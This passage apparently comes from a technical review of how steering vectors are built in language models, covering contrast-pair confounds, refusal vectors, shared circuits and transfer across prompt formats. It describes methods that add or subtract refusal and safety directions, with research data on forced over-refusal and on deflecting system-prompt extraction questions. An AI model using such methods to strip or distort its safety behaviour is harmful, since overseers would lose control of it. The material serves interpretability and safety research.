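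*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) had earlier found a direction connected with authorship itself by contrasting texts the model had written with texts by others. Adding the resulting vector made the model claim authorship of any text, including human writing, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. G. and Lindsey later found that a model uses a different mechanism to tell a user whether it wrote a reply than the one behind the automatic change in confidence, so authorship could affect a steering vector in more than one way.

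In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) deliberately contrasted supplied replies with the model's own. They averaged activations on reference answers and subtracted the average on the model's answers to the same prompts. Adding this direction during training on school mathematics raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's later test accuracy from 59.1% to 62.9%, while adding random vectors lowered it to 54.8%. The direction evidently contains something systematic, but it may not be authorship, because reference solutions can also differ from the model's in format, length and correctness.

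Suppose a researcher subtracts the model's own answers from supplied refusals. The result is

v = (own refusals − own answers) + (supplied refusals − own refusals)

The second bracket is the kind of difference Chen and colleagues measured, and adding more pairs won't remove it. Supplying both sides helps but may not be enough. In the template design, the model would probably have written a compliant opening after a harmless request, so a refusal is unexpected. After a harmful request, the compliant reply is the unexpected one. The surprise would therefore enter the vector with opposite signs, and averaging a vector from harmless requests with one from harmful requests might cancel much of it.

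One clear advantage of supplied refusals is that the text is certain to contain a refusal. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, work with models that process images and text, some of which have had little safety training. Such a model may answer a question about trading bitcoin even when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) forbids the subject. The activations with the instruction minus those without it would then mostly capture the instruction's wording. Yang and colleagues instead append a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to the question and subtract the activation for the question alone.

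Their comparison has no compliant reply, so the vector also contains whatever distinguishes the start of a reply from the end of a prompt. Appending "Sure," instead of a refusal might produce part of the same vector. On one set of questions that LLaVA 1.5 7B was supposed to refuse, their complete method produced refusals 95% of the time, while a method that takes its vector from system prompts produced none. But the complete method also trains a small network to decide when and how to change the activations, so the fixed refusals may not explain the difference.

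Other researchers use the same source for the replies on both sides. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the model writes both replies, one under a system prompt with instructions to behave well and one under a malicious system prompt. Keeping these prompts in place while recording the activations lets their wording affect the vector, but removing them means the model processes replies that it might not have written without them. *VSPO* (2026) starts from a small model's replies and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in two opposite directions. Claude is then the outside writer for both sides, though the vector will include anything else that it tends to change along with the intended property.

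### The designs compared

The table lists what each design removes from the vector and what it leaves in, assuming the researcher chose the texts carefully. It includes the prompt contrasts from earlier sections and the contrast between answer letters.

| Design | What cancels | What stays in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests minus harmless ones from another dataset | The chat template and little else | Harm, refusal, and the topic, wording and length of the requests |
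| Harmful requests minus the same requests with a few words changed | Most of the topic and sentence structure | Harm, refusal and the changed words |
| Harmful requests the model refused minus harmful ones it answered | Harmfulness as a broad category | Refusal, and whatever made the model refuse, such as severity or blunt wording |
| Refusing openings minus compliant openings, after the same harmless requests | The request and nearly all the requested content | Refusal, stock phrases, tone, and the surprise of an unexpected refusal |
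| A request with a refusing opening minus the same request alone | The request | Refusal, the words of the opening, and the difference between a reply and the end of a prompt |
| Refusals of harmful requests minus harmful replies | The harmfulness of the request, and its topic if the requests match | Refusal, stock phrases and length, with harmful content subtracted |
| Harmful replies minus benign replies | The fact that both replies comply | Harm in the request and the reply, topic and wording |
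| The model's own replies under two opposite system prompts | The user's request and the author of the replies | The intended behavior, style, length, and possibly traces of the system prompts |
| One reply that another model rewrites in two opposite ways | The request, the author and much of the content | The intended property and anything else the rewriting changes |
| The same question with two different answer letters | The question and nearly all the wording | The behavior each letter stands for, and the letter itself if it is more common on one side |

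## Do vectors built in different ways have the same effect?

Vectors built in different ways often produce similar refusal rates, especially at high steering strengths. Their effects differ more at moderate strengths, and the model may give different reasons for refusing. Equal refusal rates therefore don't show that two vectors encode the same concept.

### Three vectors for one kind of refusal

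In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three ways to build a refusal vector. The first was an ordinary prompt contrast, the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at a template token. They trained the other two vectors, adjusting each one step by step until adding it changed the model's replies as intended. In next-token training, the goal was to make the words of a set of sample replies more likely. In preference training, it was to make one reply to a request, such as a refusal, more likely than its opposite, such as an answer.

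All three vectors made the models refuse almost every harmless request:

| Vector added | Gemma 2 2B: harmless requests refused | Llama 3.2 3B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Prompt contrast | 100% | 97% |
| Next-token training | 97% | 100% |
| Preference training | 100% | 100% |

Yet the cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The differences between the vectors may have no effect, which would fit Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that outputs can't identify a single vector, or they may change something that a count of refusals doesn't measure.

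*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that vectors trained on the same task with different random seeds had low cosines with each other. Some of the distance between the three refusal vectors may therefore come from training rather than from the choice of prompts or replies.

### Finding and swapping circuits

Cheng and colleagues asked whether the three vectors also work through the same parts of the model. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that together produce a behavior. The components here are attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and MLPs, small networks that process each token separately. Each component reads the residual stream and adds to it, so it can affect every later component. Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 such connections from the steering layer onward.

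To score the connections, the researchers ran the model on the same text with and without steering. They looked at points in the reply where the two runs favored different next tokens, for example "Sorry" with steering and "Sure" without. A connection's score is the change in the gap between those two tokens' logits when that connection carries its steered value and everything else stays unsteered. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so they estimated the score as

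score ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · g

Here u is the output of the earlier component, and g is how fast the logit gap changes with the input to the later component, averaged over ten steering strengths up to full strength. They then averaged the scores over all points where the runs disagreed.

The highest-scoring connections form the circuit. To check that a circuit is sufficient, the researchers steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They measured

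faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap without steering) / (gap with full steering − gap without steering)

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole effect on the logits. With the prompt-contrast vector, about 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama were enough to reach 0.85, the researchers' threshold. The connections outside the circuit had almost no effect on their own.

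The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits that each contained 10% of the connections would overlap by about 10%. Steering with one vector through another vector's circuit also kept most of the effect, while random circuits twice as large kept less than 10%.

This is strong evidence that the three vectors raise refusals through largely the same components. But the vectors were not fully independent, because some of the sample replies for the learned vectors came from a model steered with the prompt-contrast vector. Cheng and colleagues also applied all three at the same layer, the one that worked best for the prompt contrast.

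Two steering vectors could act through the same circuit but encode different concepts. For example, if perceived harm leads a model to refuse, a harmfulness vector and a refusal vector could both act through the components that produce the words of a refusal.

### What attention heads copy and where they look

An attention head gives each available token a weight, which determines where the head looks. It then copies a transformed version of those tokens' activations in proportion to the weights. Steering could change the weights or the copied content. Cheng and colleagues tested this by holding one of them at its unsteered value while they steered with the prompt-contrast vector. The table shows how many harmless requests the models still refused:

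| Held at its unsteered value | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Where the heads look | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| What the heads copy | 43% | 1% | 51% |

Across these tests and similar ones on harmful requests, holding constant which tokens the attention heads attend to reduced the effect by an average of 8.83%, compared with 64% for holding constant the information they copy. The steering vector also acts through the MLPs, since keeping it out of their input reduced the effect by 45%.

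Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The researchers added the same vector s at every token, and a head's weights w_j sum to 1. Leaving aside the rescaling that the model applies before attention, the head's output is

Σ w_j·(h_j + s)·W = Σ w_j·h_j·W + s·W

where h_j is the unsteered activation at token j and W is the head's copying transformation. The added part, s·W, is the same wherever the head looks. A vector added at only one or two tokens might depend much more on the weights.

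Cheng and colleagues also looked at which words s·W makes more likely. For one Gemma head, all three vectors gave words related to prohibition. For a later head, the prompt-contrast and preference vectors gave words related to harm, but the next-token vector did not. So the vectors can differ in content even within a shared circuit.

The finding about attention may not apply to steering in general. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that which tokens the attention heads attend to matters little when steering a mathematics model near its last layer. But *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found the opposite in Ouro, a looped transformer that runs the same layers several times. Giving an unsteered run only the attention weights from a steered run produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering and none without steering.

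### Eleven kinds of refusal

The three vectors in that comparison all concern harmful requests. Joad and colleagues instead compared vectors for the 11 groups of requests described earlier. They built each vector from 32 harmless requests and 32 that call for refusal or another kind of non-compliance.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The vectors for crime and hate speech were very similar, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for crime and incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.40. Vectors built from new sets of 32 prompts from the same source had average cosines of at least 0.95 with each other, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

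The source dataset may explain some of the pattern. For ten of the vectors, the subtracted prompts are harmless ones from WildGuardMix, while most of the requests they are subtracted from come from other datasets. The vector for unsafe requests from the CoCoNot dataset had a cosine of 0.72 with the vector for CoCoNot's unanswerable requests, but only 0.66 with the general safety vector from WildGuardMix. However, the unsafe-request vector had cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 with safety vectors from a third dataset, so the reason for refusing also matters.

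Son and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison using 213 sets of four prompts, with each set sharing a topic and format. In each set, one prompt is about something fictional or unknowable, one is a request for something unsafe, and the other two are their answerable controls. Subtracting the controls gave one vector for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two vectors were most similar, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

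This suggests that the two kinds of refusal have a lot in common once topic and format match. But the peak came a quarter to halfway through the network, and Mishra and colleagues found that activations at template tokens that early contain little information about a model's decision. The shared part may therefore reflect another difference between both kinds of problematic prompt and their controls.

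The vectors weren't interchangeable as detectors, either. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate unsafe prompts from their controls, and it was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts.

#### Which prompts went into the vectors?

Joad and colleagues describe their contrast in two ways. In their methods section, they use dataset labels to group requests by whether a model should decline or answer them. Elsewhere, they describe the same vectors as the difference between harmful requests the model actually refused and harmless ones it answered.

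A vector based on labels (whether the model should decline a request) could differ from one based on behavior (whether it does decline). If a model answers all the harmless requests and half the ones it should decline, the label-based vector contains only half as much refusal as the behavior-based one.

The label "over-refusal" is also misleading. The researchers say this vector covers harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, but according to their description of the data, it contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones. That would make it another vector for harmful versus harmless requests, which fits its cosine similarity of 0.63 with the general safety vector.

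### Is there one shared control?

Joad and colleagues compared the vectors' effects by steering three models on 200 prompts, with 50 each of refused harmful, answered harmful, refused harmless and answered harmless prompts. At a strength of 100, every vector made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the vectors act as one shared control over whether the model refuses.

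But when a model refuses nearly everything, there is little room for the vectors to differ. A separate series of runs on Gemma shows clearer differences at moderate strengths. The table gives the range of refusal rates on harmless prompts:

| Strength | Seven vectors for safety and content policy | Four vectors for unclear requests or ones beyond the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29% | 20–24% |
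| 30 | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% |

All the vectors have length 1, so a given strength adds the same amount of each vector. At strengths 30 and 60, the two ranges don't overlap.

A shared control could still explain this if the safety vectors contain more of whatever triggers refusal. The other vectors would then produce the same results at higher strengths, and some do. At strength 30, the crime vector made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. At strength 60, the vector for requests that treat the model as a person had almost the same effect (100% and 66%). The data therefore suggest that the vectors trade off the two refusal rates similarly, but at different strengths.

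The unsteered model's refusal rate on harmless prompts is unclear in these runs. Because of how the researchers chose the prompts, it should be 50%, but with a refusal vector added at strength 10, the model refused only 20% to 29%. Adding a refusal vector shouldn't make a model refuse less, so the prompts or labels may have differed between runs. Comparing vectors at the same strength is therefore safer than comparing them with the unsteered model.

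The pattern also has an exception in Qwen 7B. Ten of the vectors made the model refuse at least 90% of harmless prompts, but with the vector for incomplete requests, it refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, which is about what it should do without steering. When experiments instead suppressed a safety vector's direction, many refusals of unclear or impossible requests remained, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

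### A shared core and specialized features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. For each of the 11 groups, they ranked 16,384 features in each of three Gemma layers by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. They kept the top 1,000. In each layer, every pair of groups shared at least 731 of these features, while two random lists of that length would share about 61.

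The paper interprets this as a shared core of refusal features plus a tail of specialized ones for particular reasons or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Each vector would then be a different mix of the same features. The core would raise refusals, and the tail would affect how the model explains them. Adding the average direction of a group's top ten features also raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects.

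The size of the core is uncertain. The researchers report that 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists at each layer, but this can't be right if some pairs of lists shared only 731 to 787. The length of the lists may also exaggerate the overlap. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any one token, so many of the top 1,000 may barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. If many features tied, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could put the same ones on every list.

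Shared features don't necessarily represent refusal, either. A language model labeled one of them as requests with missing input when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for malware and doxxing when given only examples about crime. Steering with the core and the tail separately would more directly test what each contributes.

### Different reasons for refusing

The vectors differ more clearly in what the model says when it refuses. In Joad and colleagues' test on 25 harmful prompts, a language model classified the reasons that each of the three steered models gave for refusing. With the vector for incomplete requests, Gemma's refusals mostly treated the request as unclear (76%). Most of the safety vectors led mainly to refusals on safety or ethical grounds. When the prompt asked how to steal money from an old woman, the model replied that it didn't understand, that it had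 no body or that it wasn't a lawyer, depending on the vector.

Each vector was less closely linked to a particular reason in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma. The vector for requests that treat the model as a person always made Gemma cite its limitations, but the most common reason with that vector in both Llama and Qwen was safety.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tests whether a vector can change the wording of a refusal while the model keeps refusing. It uses Gemma 2 9B and three small sets of prompts: harmful requests, questions about the model's own instructions, and ordinary factual questions. The model often deflects questions about its instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", by describing itself as a language model rather than saying that the answer would be harmful.

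They built a harm vector by subtracting the average activation for factual questions from the average for harmful requests, then added it while the model responded to ten questions about its instructions. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same length. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, it now replied that it couldn't provide information that might be used to harm others.

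The reverse test added a vector for questions about the model itself while the model responded to harmful requests. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, an increase of 2.54. The harm vector's increase was 7.82, about three times as large, although Khindkar and Povarova describe its effect as about ten times larger. The ratio is only rough because the two counts use different word lists. The list for safety refusals includes "I cannot provide", so part of the harm vector's increase may reflect more formulaic refusals rather than more emphasis on harm.

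#### One mechanism or two?

Khindkar and Povarova argue that separate circuits produce the two kinds of refusal, rather than two detectors feeding a shared later stage. As part of their evidence, they report that the directions from linear classifiers for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. But each classifier used just ten prompts per side, and the harm classifier's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the difference-of-means direction for the same contrast.

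Their main argument comes from suppressing features associated with each kind of refusal at three of Gemma's 42 layers. Suppressing the features for questions about the model had some effect at layer 9, while suppressing those for harm had a clear effect only from layer 20. At layer 31, suppressing the harm features also affected refusals of questions about the model.

This evidence doesn't rule out a shared later stage, because two detectors could work at different depths and still feed into it. If they did, we would expect the overlap at layer 31. The result also doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding of shared circuits, because their three vectors were all for harmful requests. Comparing the circuits for harmful requests with those for questions about the model would better test the disagreement.

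### Why equal refusal rates can mislead

A model may decline because a request seems harmful, unclear or beyond its abilities, so vectors for these three reasons could all produce the same refusal rate. The reply inversion task showed a similar problem for harmfulness and refusal.

Joad and colleagues compared two vectors in Gemma. For the first, they took the average activation for harmful requests the model refused and subtracted the average for harmless requests it answered. For the second, they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones the model had wrongly refused. Both vectors contrast refused requests with answered ones, but only the first also contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones.

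If harm and refusal were perpendicular directions of equal length and nothing else differed, the two vectors would be (1, 1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The measured cosine was about 0.10. Noise can't explain such a low value, because vectors built from separate halves of the data had average cosines of 0.92 for the contrast with harmful requests and 0.77 for the one with only harmless requests.

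The vector built from harmful requests therefore has little in common with whatever distinguishes the harmless requests that Gemma wrongly refuses. It may mostly encode harm, which would be plausible at layer 20, about halfway through the network. The wrongly refused requests may also have unusual wording that changes the direction of their vector. In either case, a vector that makes Gemma refuse harmless requests doesn't necessarily capture why Gemma refuses some of them without steering.

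## What do answer formats and templates add, and does the vector survive when they change?

A multiple-choice format can add a direction for the answer token, such as the letter A, and a template can add any other difference it creates between the two sides of a contrast pair. Changing the format often changes the vector's direction a lot but its average effect only a little. The effect still varies widely across inputs. In tests on Llama 2, steering pushed roughly a third of inputs away from the intended behavior, whichever format the researchers used.

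### How a letter gets into the vector

Contrastive Activation Addition records each activation at an answer letter. If the designer always lists the refusing option first, every text on the refusing side ends in "A" and every text on the compliant side ends in "B", so the letters differ as consistently as the decisions do. Adding the vector would then push the model towards "A", and a test that also lists the refusing option first would count this as more refusal.

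Let d be the shift from complying to refusing, L the shift from "B" to "A", and p the share of pairs in which A is the refusing answer. Under the additive model,

v = d + (2p − 1)·L

With p = 1, the vector contains all of L, and with p = 0.5 it contains none. If a coin flip decides the order in each of 250 pairs, about 6% of L typically remains. Splitting the orders exactly in half removes this remainder.

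Balancing cancels L only in the average. Each pair's difference is still d + L or d − L. If L is perpendicular to d and three times as long, each of these differences has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with v, even though v equals d.

Balanced pairs still share a format. Anything the format adds equally to both sides cancels, but the format may also change how the model represents refusal. At the answer letter, the model refuses by choosing a labeled option, and it may represent that choice differently from a refusal it writes in its own words. This could help explain why Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing option but, at the same strength, didn't change the ratings of free-text answers.

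### Forty datasets and two models

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested how Contrastive Activation Addition affects individual inputs and whether its vectors still work when the prompt changes. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the datasets came from a collection that a language model had written to test traits such as political views, personality and willingness to accept new goals. One question is whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by being secretive, with the options "No" and "Yes".

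They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it. They split the intended answers equally between A and B, and also between "Yes" and "No" where those were the options.

For each test question, they measured the gap

m = logit(intended answer) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to m against strength and called its slope steerability. If m is −2 at strength −1, 0 without steering and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

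Steerability varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Some datasets split into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

The answer tokens explained part of this. Although the pairs were balanced, many vectors moved the model more easily when the intended answer had a particular letter. The letter varied by dataset, with B favored for questions about accepting a neutral change of goals and A for one set about self-awareness. Vectors also tended to work better when the intended answer was "Yes".

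This can produce a positive average change even when steering fails on many questions. Suppose steering raises m by 1 because of the behavior, but also favors A over B by 2. Then m rises by 3 when A is the intended answer and falls by 1 when B is. If each is the intended answer equally often, the average change is +1, but m falls on half the questions.

The preference could have entered a balanced vector because the effect of a letter varies from question to question, so it doesn't cancel perfectly. Or the vector may contain no letter direction, and the later layers may turn the same signal into one letter more easily than the other. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode spurious factors, but their measurements can't distinguish these two explanations. Better pairs would help only if the first explanation is right.

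Correcting for the model's usual preference for a letter wouldn't remove this bias either, because that preference affects m before steering, while the bias affects how much steering changes m. Answer tokens explained a large share of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others.

#### Changing the surrounding prompt

To test transfer, the researchers added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it before the user's question or used it to replace the system prompt. They built a vector under one prompt, tested it under another, and compared it with a vector built under the test prompt:

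relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with the test prompt's own vector

They scaled the vectors to the same length so that a longer vector wouldn't have an advantage. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and compare the order of two sets of values:

| Quantities compared | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability under the original prompt and under changed prompts | 0.89 | 0.69 |
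| Difference in unsteered behavior between two prompts, and relative steerability | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Difference in unsteered behavior between two prompts, and cosine between their vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

Vectors that worked under the original prompt tended to work under the changed prompts, although steerability was lower on average, especially in Qwen. The more a sentence changed the model's unsteered behavior, the more it changed the vector's direction. The change in behavior had a weaker effect on how well the vector transferred, but this is still a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

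These prompts are a demanding test because they include explicit instructions to show or avoid the trait. But every prompt keeps the multiple-choice format, which makes the test easier and leaves open whether a vector built at answer letters would work in ordinary conversation.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behavior had only one dataset, so a dataset could be hard to steer because models represent the behavior in a complicated way or because the questions are poorly written.

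### Seven formats for the same questions

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, kept the questions and changed the format around them. Braun later expanded these experiments into a thesis. The paper and the thesis both use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets from the same model-written collection.

The researchers varied whether a prompt ended in an answer letter, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and included five worked examples of the behavior or its opposite. These components combine into seven formats, since without any of them the two prompts in a pair would be identical.

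Each vector was built from 250 training samples and tested on 500 others. Every format moved the model towards the intended answers on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the format, 29% to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way. The dataset made a much larger difference. In the six datasets easiest to steer, 9.5% to 22.5% of samples moved the wrong way, compared with around half in the six hardest.

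The vectors from different formats often pointed in quite different directions, as described in the earlier discussion of reading before and during a reply. These differences mattered for individual samples, even though the formats had similar averages. Braun found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer whichever format was used, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The samples that responded varied much more between formats. Results for the format with only worked examples even correlated negatively with those for many of the others, so it tended to help where they failed.

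#### Agreement among the differences

Braun and colleagues looked for a property of the training pairs that would predict which datasets were easy to steer. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between its activation difference and the final vector. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

The separation between the two sides along the vector was also a good predictor. Separation here means the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each side. When the sides overlap a lot, no single shift can move most of one side to where the other lies.

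The disagreement also shortens the vector, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel when averaged. In the thesis, the typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences within a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would be 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

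Answer letters could account for some of this. In the earlier formula, each difference is d + L or d − L. If letters were the only source of disagreement, L would be about 1.7 times as long as d at a ratio of 2, and about 3.9 times as long at a ratio of 4. Real pairs disagree for other reasons too, so these figures are upper limits on L's length relative to d.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from vector length. The researchers added each vector without rescaling it, so a dataset with more cancellation got a shorter vector, which has a smaller effect even if its direction is just as good. The link between agreement and wrong-way samples is better evidence, because shortening a vector weakens its effect but doesn't reverse it.

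High agreement among the differences doesn't guarantee better steering, either. Braun reports that adding instructions made the differences agree much more closely, but the vectors steered no better. This is probably because every pair in a dataset used much the same two instructions, so the differences agreed on the instructions' wording as well as on the behavior. Agreement shows that something differs consistently between the two sides of the pairs, but a confound can be as consistent as the intended property.

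#### What the thesis can't settle

Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how a model represents a behavior, and that better training data is unlikely to fix it. The experiments show only that changing the format around the same questions didn't fix it. Rewriting the questions and answers might have worked, because that would also change their topics, wording and clarity.

The thesis lists other limits. It covers one model and only multiple-choice questions, and it tests every vector on the same prompt format, which may favor vectors built from similar prompts. It also shows only that agreement and reliable steering are correlated, not that agreement causes reliable steering, since a behavior with one clear direction inside the model could produce both.

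In the datasets that were hard to steer, the two sides overlapped along the steering vector, but trained classifiers found directions that separated them. This result supports Braun's conclusion less than it may seem to. It doesn't show that the model represents the behavior clearly along a direction that the difference of means misses, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with so many dimensions and so few examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

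### What differs in a pair about formality?

Templates for open-ended prompts avoid answer letters but leave more room for the prompts in a pair to differ in other ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath built a formality vector from 50 pairs, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. Their printed example contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went."

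Both prompts mention the quarter, but little else matches:

| Property | Professional prompt | Casual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | Text message |
| Reader | Unstated, but probably a colleague or client | A friend |
| Task | Summarize results | Share news |
| Subject | Performance | The quarter in general |
| Likely reply | Several paragraphs, with a greeting and a sign-off | A line or two |
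| Last word | *performance* | *went* |

The two prompts are also about equally formal, since both are plain commands. They differ in how formal the requested reply should be. The vector therefore represents the model preparing for a certain kind of writing task more than formal language.

Averaging over 50 pairs would remove differences in medium and reader only if these varied independently of formality across the pairs. If most formal prompts ask for workplace documents and most casual ones ask for messages to friends, these differences stay in the vector at nearly full weight.

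The evaluation wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath scored the steered replies with a formality classifier, and a vector that mostly encoded business email would also raise that score. A better test would use formal and informal writing in the same medium, such as two emails to the same client.

Their example pairs for other traits vary in how closely the two sides match. The agreeableness pair contrasts a warm and a sharp response to the same proposal from a colleague. The truthfulness pair contrasts an accurate summary of an event with made-up details about it, so the vector could encode fiction writing as well as dishonesty.

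### Pairs that differ in one word

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses a much more closely matched pair for formality, "I need to go" and "I gotta go". The speaker, message and situation are the same, and the sentences are examples of more and less formal wording rather than instructions to write that way. Steering with the resulting vector made the model's emails more or less colloquial.

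Even this vector had effects beyond language. The researchers used UniAR, a model that generates text and images with the same weights. Adding the vector during image generation to increase formality produced more formal clothing and a more luxurious, minimalist style. The sentence pairs contain nothing about clothes, so this association probably comes from the model, and better matching wouldn't remove it. The evidence is a set of example images from one model, and the researchers didn't measure how often the effect occurred.

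One-word pairs have their own confound. In the emotion pairs described earlier, such as the happy and the sad chef, one prompt always ends in *happy* and the other in *sad*, and the researchers read the activations at those words. Averaging over many subjects removes the effect of the subject but not of the words. The vector must therefore contain every difference between the words *happy* and *sad*, as well as the difference in emotion.

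Transfer between text and images helps show how much a vector encodes beyond the format of its contrast pairs. The researchers also built vectors from pairs of edited images, such as a happier and a sadder version of the same person. Across eight concepts in UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors when steering images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors when steering text.

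The result for image vectors is more informative because their contrast pairs contain no sentences, so their effect can't come from a sentence's last word. A text vector might change an image just because the model has learned to draw what words describe. The text and image vectors for emotion also had a cosine similarity of 0.47, far above chance.

Some concepts transferred less well. Vectors for left and right had almost no effect across formats, and image vectors for size worked poorly on text in the three models tested. A vector can still work after a very large change of format, but this depends on the concept.

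### When construction makes little difference

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where vectors built in different ways did not differ in how well they steered, which suggests that the choice of pairs doesn't decide everything. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a supposed opinion from a Stanford professor. They counted the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as faithful if it mentioned the cue.

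They built vectors in four ways:

- subtracting the average activation on the model's own reasoning that ignored the cue from the average on reasoning that mentioned it
- making the same subtraction with ready-made passages
- training a vector to make passages about a particular cue more likely
- training a vector to make one general passage more likely, in which the model decides to consider the hints in the problem

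The researchers scaled all four vectors to the same length and added them throughout the model's reasoning. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all four vectors raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 24 to 28 percentage points. On the other two question sets, the four effects were smaller but again similar. The vector from the model's own reasoning raised the share by 10 points on one set and by 6 on the other, GPQA, which contains difficult science questions.

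On MMLU, that vector barely changed how often the model picked the cued option (from 32% to 35% of answers). It had a larger effect on whether the model mentioned the cue when it picked that option, with the share of those answers that left it out falling from 31% to 5%.

#### Where the vector came from and where it was used

Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors with one cue or question set and tested them on another. A transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the vector built for the test setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across question sets), but only weakly with its own effect in the setting where it was built (0.11 and 0.22). In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from question sets where steering did nothing still raised acknowledgment on GPQA.

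The correlations are high partly because both effects in B come from the same questions and the same unsteered answers. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for question sets. Smaller samples also lower a correlation. When the researchers corrected for this, both correlations were consistent with 1, although the estimate for cues was imprecise.

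This gives a different reading of Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Their main tests built and tested each vector on the same dataset, so a dataset could be easy to steer either because its training pairs give a good vector or because its test questions respond to many vectors. For faithfulness, Nguyen and colleagues' results favor the second explanation, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets.

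Differences between settings could partly come from differences between layers, because the researchers chose a layer separately for each combination of model, cue and question set. They chose it using a classifier that fitted its training data perfectly but often did only slightly better than chance on new data from GPQA. In Gemma 3 12B, the chosen layers for the four GPQA cues ranged from 7 to 41.

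The similarity between the four methods is less surprising given that they all aim at the same behavior. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from the model's own reasoning and from ready-made passages had a cosine similarity of 0.80. In the two smaller models, the methods had little effect, so there was little room for them to differ. Equal rates of acknowledgment also don't mean that the vectors encode the same thing, as the comparisons of refusal vectors showed.

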